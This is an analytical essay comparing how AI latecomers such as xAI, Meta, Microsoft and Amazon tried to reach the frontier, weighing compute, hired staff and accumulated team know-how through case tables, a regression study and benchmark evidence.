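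Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to November 18. Gemini 4 Argon came sixth on the new version 5 of the index. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more and took first place, although only selected users could try it. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was slightly better than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also released new models, and Neon ranked third.

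Google's rank fell before most of the reported departures and recovered after them, the opposite of what one would expect if its rank had depended on those researchers. But the recovery came too soon to settle whether it did. Google must have designed Gemini 4 and begun training it months before its release, when many of the people who left were still there, and they may have done much of the work on it.

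Google was also better placed than anyone to absorb the loss. It designs its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that only OpenAI was using more computing power at the end of 2025. Google will probably not release models designed without the departed researchers until 2027.

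## What the comparison can show about compute, staff and know-how

Three rival hypotheses could explain why some latecomers caught up and others did not. The compute hypothesis is that a developer's position depends on how much computing power it can use for research and training. The hiring hypothesis is that a company mainly lacks people who have built leading models, and that it can hire them. The know-how hypothesis is that the skill lies in teams that have trained several generations of models together, and that no company can acquire it quickly.

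Investors have believed first in compute and then in staff. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes a time when Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic looked like the five "finalists", because they had GPT-4-level models and enough capital to keep scaling. It then describes newer laboratories, including Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, that claimed talent as their advantage instead.

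If compute determines who reaches the frontier, a developer should catch up within months of getting a large cluster to work, whoever runs it, and keep its place until a competitor has more compute. If hired staff matter most, a company that already has chips should improve in about the time it takes to build one model, and the developer it hired from should weaken. If team know-how matters most, catching up should take several generations of models, and the loss of any one person should matter little. New teams should also fall behind when the tests change, because they have had less time to learn what works outside the tasks they targeted.

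### Nine attempts compared

In the table, a model is competitive if it matched a level the leaders had reached no more than six months earlier. The month counts run from the founding of the company or team to the model's release. Safe Superintelligence is missing because it has released nothing.

| Attempt | Main inputs | Start and first competitive model | Months | Best rank | Latest position (October to December 2026) |
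|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, founding team | 11 experienced researchers, 100,000 chips | July 2023, Grok 3 in February 2025 | 19 | 1st (July 2025) | replaced by the rebuilt team |
| xAI, rebuilt team | newer cluster, new staff, Cursor's data | March 2026, Grok 4.5 in July 2026 | 4 | level with the 2nd developer (August 2026) | no model in the top six |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | more than 50 recruits, stake in Scale AI, much more compute | June 2025, Muse Spark in April 2026 | 9 | 2nd developer (October 2026) | no model in the top six; 4th on Arena |
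| Microsoft AI | Inflection's team, own chips, rights to OpenAI's methods | March 2024, MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 | 26 (7 after the contract changed) | 13th on Arena (August 2025) | no model in the top six |
| Amazon, Nova | Adept's team, own chips | 2023, none | – | never near the top | mostly discontinued |
| Amazon, Ergo | new team under existing staff, newest Trainium chips | about January 2026, Ergo in December 2026 | 11 | 32nd on Agent Arena | the same |
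| DeepSeek | staff trained in China, few chips | mid-2023, R1 in January 2025 | about 18 | 5 points behind the leader on Arena (February 2025) | 26 points behind the leader |
| Moonshot | staff trained in China, few chips | March 2023, Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 or an earlier model | at most 37 | 3rd (July 2026) | 12 points behind the leader |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI veterans, $2 billion | February 2025, none clearly | – | first model 19 points behind the leader | far behind |

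Which models qualify depends a good deal on the cutoff. Ergo qualifies by about a week, and a three-month limit would exclude both Ergo and MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft qualifies only on tests it chose. The choice of index matters too, since Grok 4.3 would have qualified in April 2026 on the version then in use but looked much weaker on the next one.

How quickly these companies caught up does not correspond to how much compute they used. xAI's founding team and DeepSeek each took about a year and a half to catch up, although xAI trained Grok 3 on roughly 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for the model underneath R1. Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from catching up once, though they held it back later.

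The three fastest attempts all began inside companies that already had clusters, training software and data, so counting from their starting dates makes them look faster than they were. *Life After Llama* correctly counts nine months from the founding of Meta's laboratory to Muse Spark, but the laboratory inherited the chips and records of a company that had trained four generations of Llama. xAI's rebuilt team took four months, but it hardly started from nothing either, since the company finished the base model for Grok 4.5 only two months after Musk announced the rebuilding.

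Latecomers have found it harder to stay near the top than to get there. xAI held first place for a month in 2025. Six developers were near the top in July 2026, but by November 18 the top three models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). All three companies had been at the frontier before any of the latecomers reached it.

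This fits the know-how hypothesis, but it fits the compute hypothesis equally well, because the same three companies were using the most compute of the five Epoch AI covered.

### A regression on 809 models

A larger sample might separate the two. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open-weight models from a public leaderboard, and none were reasoning models. The paper uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge, and an estimate of its training compute from the six-operations rule.

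They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, such as published methods. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models score than others trained with the same compute in the same period. This is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

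Across all the models, b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared progress between the first and last periods was worth 7.5 times as much compute. The developer effects can also be converted into compute:

compute factor = 10^(developer effect / b)

Microsoft's effect of 1.407 means that its models did as well as those of small developers that used about 60 times the compute.

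Mertens and colleagues divided the differences in scores among these causes by adding the causes to the equation in every possible order and averaging the results. Compute accounted for 32% of the differences in the whole sample and 45% among ten major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects accounted for 14 to 34% and shared progress for 3 to 10%. A third to a half of the differences remained unexplained.

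Compute appears to matter much more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, had a corrected score of 30.2%, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 84.6%. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Scaling alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, but they rose by only 2.5. Developer effects contributed 0.3.

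Skill mattered more below the frontier than at it. The compute that major developers needed to reach a corrected score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the reduction. Knowing how to train efficiently seems to help companies most with small models that need little compute.

### Why the frontier result says little about rank

The figure of 80 to 90% describes how the frontier moved over two years in which training compute grew about 5,000-fold, not what separates competitors in the same month. Two leading developers may differ in compute by a factor of two, and among the larger models of major developers b was only 0.47. By that estimate, doubling compute would raise a score of 80% to about 82%.

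The developer effects were larger. In the same group of 61 large models, xAI's effect exceeded Meta's by 0.80, equivalent to about 50 times the compute. This agrees with the contrast between Grok 3 and Llama 4, though the sample ended before Llama 4 came out. The estimate is rough because the group contains only a few models from each company. In the full sample, xAI's compute factor is about 13, but the margin of error runs from less than 1 to several hundred. The effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

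Microsoft's factor of 60 also leaves out some of the compute behind its models. Its models in those years came mostly from the small Phi family, which it trained partly on text generated by larger models, and the regression doesn't count the larger models' compute. This makes Microsoft look like one of the most efficient developers in the sample, although it had no model near the frontier.

The study's most serious weakness is undisclosed compute. For 16 models, including the largest closed ones, it had to use outside estimates from a single website. The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the contribution of scaling would drop from 2.9 to about 2.1 but would still be the largest part.

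Mertens and colleagues checked their result by removing all 16 models, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period. But their compute figure for it, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth as much. With this lower figure and the same b, scaling from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, rather than the study's 1.5. A proper correction would require refitting the whole equation, but the check supports the compute hypothesis much less than it appears to.

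The equation also leaves out experiments, which take up most research compute. Suppose two companies train final models of the same size, but one uses four times as much compute on trial runs and finds a better design. The regression would count their compute as equal and attribute the difference to secret sauce, even though it came from the extra compute used on trial runs.

Success brings developers more compute, which biases the result the other way. A developer with a good model wins customers and investors and uses their money to buy more chips, so its next model has more compute partly because the team was already good. The developer effect removes the influence of skill that stays constant, but not of skill that grows with the budget, so the estimate for compute includes some of the effect of that growing skill.

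The method estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so it could not detect a change of team. It would treat Meta before and after its hiring campaign as the same developer, and any improvement from the recruits would be part of the variation it leaves unexplained. That variation is large enough to make a company's average a poor guide to its next model. After allowing for release date, models from the same major developer differed in efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

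### Inputs that multiply each other

Even perfect data could not rank compute and know-how if each one multiplies the effect of the other. Suppose a laboratory's useful output is

output = compute × know-how

and compare a weak laboratory, with 10 units of compute and 1 of know-how, with a strong one that has 100 and 10. Their outputs are 10 and 1,000. Giving the weak laboratory the extra compute first raises its output from 10 to 100, and the know-how then adds another 900. Compute seems to explain 9% of the gap. In the opposite order, know-how adds the first 90 and compute the remaining 900, or 91%. Both calculations are correct, and neither input caused a fixed share of the gap.

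If we use logarithms instead, the credit each input gets depends on how much it happens to vary in the sample. Here each input is ten times larger in the strong laboratory, so each gets half. But compute grew 5,000-fold at the frontier in the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, so it was bound to get most of the credit there.

The same formula shows why compute can look decisive in one comparison and useless in another.

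| Laboratory | Compute | Know-how | Output | Gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leader B | 200 | 9 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Badly run laboratory | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |

How much compute seems to matter depends on which laboratories are compared. It seems decisive among the leaders, where B is ahead despite slightly weaker know-how, but irrelevant between B and the badly run laboratory, which have the same amount. The badly run laboratory would need 18 times its present chips to match B. It would do better to fix its methods, because it would then get more out of every chip it already owned. Meta was in a somewhat similar position in early 2025, with a huge fleet of chips and poor results from the part it used for Llama 4.

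Real inputs may not combine by simple multiplication. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a company short of researchers can make do with more chips, but if it is zero, extra chips add nothing without the people to use them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI developers' spending on staff and research compute to estimate this elasticity at 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute for each other. When they replaced the quantity of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero. Both estimates reflect a fall in the share of spending that went to wages. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so by the first measure developers seemed to be replacing staff with compute. But frontier experiments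 were growing so fast that each one became more expensive relative to wages, so by the second measure developers seemed to be spending more on experiments because staff could not replace them.

The choice between the two numbers depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. If they are, a latecomer with skilled people can manage with a modest cluster. If only large experiments are reliable, it needs both skilled people and a large cluster, and buying one without the other helps little.

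*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and proposes a direct test, in which a developer would randomly vary how much staff and experimental compute each of its teams gets. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone adds little but doubling both adds a lot, the inputs are complements. No latecomer has published such a survey.

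### Few cases and tangled causes

Four companies are too few to rule out coincidence. xAI and Meta have each ranked second or better among developers on the Intelligence Index at some point, and Microsoft and Amazon never have. If a separate coin toss for each company decided whether a yes-or-no explanation, such as "the founder is still in charge", was true of it, the explanation would match this pattern one time in 16. With ten such explanations, the chance that at least one would match is 48%.

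The companies also bought several inputs at once. In the summer of 2025, Patel and colleagues put Meta's typical offer to a recruit for the new team at $200 million over four years. In the same report, they described Meta setting up billions of dollars' worth of chips in tents to save construction time. A year later, Kan and colleagues called Meta's expansion of computing power the most aggressive they had ever seen. A researcher could have measured the effect of the hiring or the chips separately only if Meta had bought them a year or two apart.

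Different strategies also make the companies harder to compare. *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor's commentary from MBI Deep Dives, calls it surprising that no Microsoft model appears in the Intelligence Index, given the company's resources. But Microsoft's Ali Farhadi told Foley that his team's long-term mission was self-sufficiency, and talked about tuning models for particular industries. A company that wants cheap models it controls can succeed without ranking high in the index, especially if it can also sell a partner's leading model.

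The cases are also not independent. Published methods reached every developer, which makes them all more alike and hides the value of know-how. Hiring distorts the comparison more, because it changes two developers at once. When an OpenAI researcher joined Meta, Meta gained and OpenAI may have lost, so a narrower gap between them could come from either change.

Tuning for benchmarks can make a latecomer look closer to the frontier than it is. When Muse Spark 1.3 caught up with OpenAI in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) identified a single test as the largest source of its gain over the previous version. The scores it quotes for rival models match those on the test that simulates a bank's customer service department, which version 5 of the index dropped along with GDPval-AA, the test of office work. Artificial Analysis now gives the same model 37 points, below the median of 44 for comparable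 models. In the latest edition of the index, Muse Wonder Full is nine points behind Claude Opus 5.5, well within the margin of error.

Meta therefore fell in rank partly because the index dropped tests on which it was strong. This does not show that Meta had tuned its models for those tests. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, Muse Wonder scored 1,659 and Grok 4.7 scored 1,638. Both beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 1,609, on the day it took first place on the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The latecomers could therefore do some unfamiliar work well, but they were still far behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Artificial Analysis had measured at 1,812. If these scores work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Muse Wonder's work to Sonnet's about 29% of the time.

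Developers' own comparisons are less reliable still. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that in Amazon's tests, Nova 2 Pro equaled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16, but the independent index put Nova 2 Pro clearly behind Gemini 3 Pro. Users' votes produce yet another ranking. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder came fourth in the Arena ranking for the week to November 22, with 1,511 points, behind three Google models. Claude Fable 5.2, which had just led the Intelligence Index, came seventh with 1,503, the same score as the nine-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

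A model's rank also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 with little reasoning and 58 with the most, which cost ten times as much per task. It scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, at $6.95 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, at $1.27. Prices are an imperfect guide to computation, but on these figures Meta trailed OpenAI by more than the scores alone suggest.

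None of these measures covers the stronger models that the leaders hold back, and the gap between those models and the released ones could change over time. If the leaders began to delay releases for safety reasons, the latecomers would appear to catch up without having improved.

### Focus, leadership and usage data

Concentrating on one model explains some of the pattern. Amazon did better with Ergo after cutting most of the Nova range, while Microsoft released seven models at a time and stayed low in the general rankings. Google is a counterexample. It builds image, video and speech models too, yet Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Google's first large model in more than seven months at 53, 23 points above its predecessor and level with GPT-6 Astra. A company with enough people and chips can apparently support several projects. For a latecomer, focus may mostly be a way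 to put more compute and staff on its main model, so it does not really compete with the other explanations.

Leadership is harder to assess, because people tend to call a leader good after a success. Musk was in charge of xAI when it rose, fell and recovered, and Zuckerberg ran Meta during both Llama 4 and Muse, so having them in charge cannot explain the changes, though their decisions may. New research leaders are a more likely explanation, but Meta, Amazon and xAI all reorganized after bad results. If a model turns out unusually badly, partly through bad luck, the next one will probably be better whoever is in charge. Microsoft's attempt is the only one of the four whose timing came from a contract, and it produced the least impressive rank. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, but it is a reason to discount some of the credit given to the other reorganizations.

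Usage data is the most plausible separate cause. Grok's gains in coding and agentic work coincided with access to Cursor's records, and the leaders collect similar records from their own coding tools. Microsoft has owned GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, since 2018 and sells the Copilot coding assistant, but owning such data was not enough. Privacy promises to business customers may have kept it from training on much of what it holds. Meta has billions of users, but they mostly write messages and posts, from which a model learns little about repairing software. Usage data seems to be valuable when it closely matches the work a model has to do, and engineers still have to know how to use it.

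### The case for each hypothesis

The best argument that compute matters is that no developer has stayed at the top without a great deal of it. The three developers that used the most compute at the end of 2025 now hold the top three places. If rank had nothing to do with compute, the chance of those three taking the top places among the five developers in Epoch AI's table would be one in ten. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had skilled staff but few chips, came close to the top and then fell behind on harder tests.

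The three leaders also have more compute because customers pay for their models, so their rank partly explains their chip supply. Microsoft's measurements also suggest that very large pretraining runs are not essential. Suleyman's claim that MAI-Base-2 took a quarter of the compute of the base model behind GPT-5.6, reported by 凤凰网, implies about 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's model. That would be less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, which is far weaker and a year and a half older. The calculation assumes that Microsoft's utilization stayed at 20%, and it excludes reinforcement learning and experiments, where OpenAI may have used much more compute. The leaders may need a large total supply of compute rather than the largest single run.

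Meta provides the best argument for hiring. Its new laboratory took nine months to reach fourth place, about the time one would expect for a single new model. xAI's founders built the early Grok models with a modest number of chips, which also supports the case for hiring.

Predictions that losing researchers would hurt AI companies have mostly failed. OpenAI and xAI both did well after losing many of their best-known researchers. Hiring experts has not always worked, as Thinking Machines found. It seems to help most when a company has plenty of chips but lacks a particular skill. Once the experts' methods are in the code and their colleagues have learned them, the company depends less on the experts themselves, which would explain why it can survive their departure.

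The best evidence for the importance of accumulated know-how is how the latecomers did after they caught up. xAI and Meta both matched the leaders on one set of tests, then fell behind again when the tests became harder and less familiar. Google, by contrast, fell behind for months and then returned to the top three. OpenAI's resilience is further evidence, since a team's shared routines should outlast any one member, as are Microsoft's gradual gains in utilization.

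Experience did not protect Meta from the failure of Llama 4, though. Know-how can go out of date, and a team can lack the kind it needs next. The know-how hypothesis is also the hardest to disprove, because outsiders can't observe a team's routines and so can credit them with any success that chips and hiring don't explain. Testing it requires a prediction made in advance. For example, if Meta and Microsoft keep their present teams together through two or three more generations of models, they should narrow their lag behind the leaders even in a year when their share of the industry's compute does not grow.
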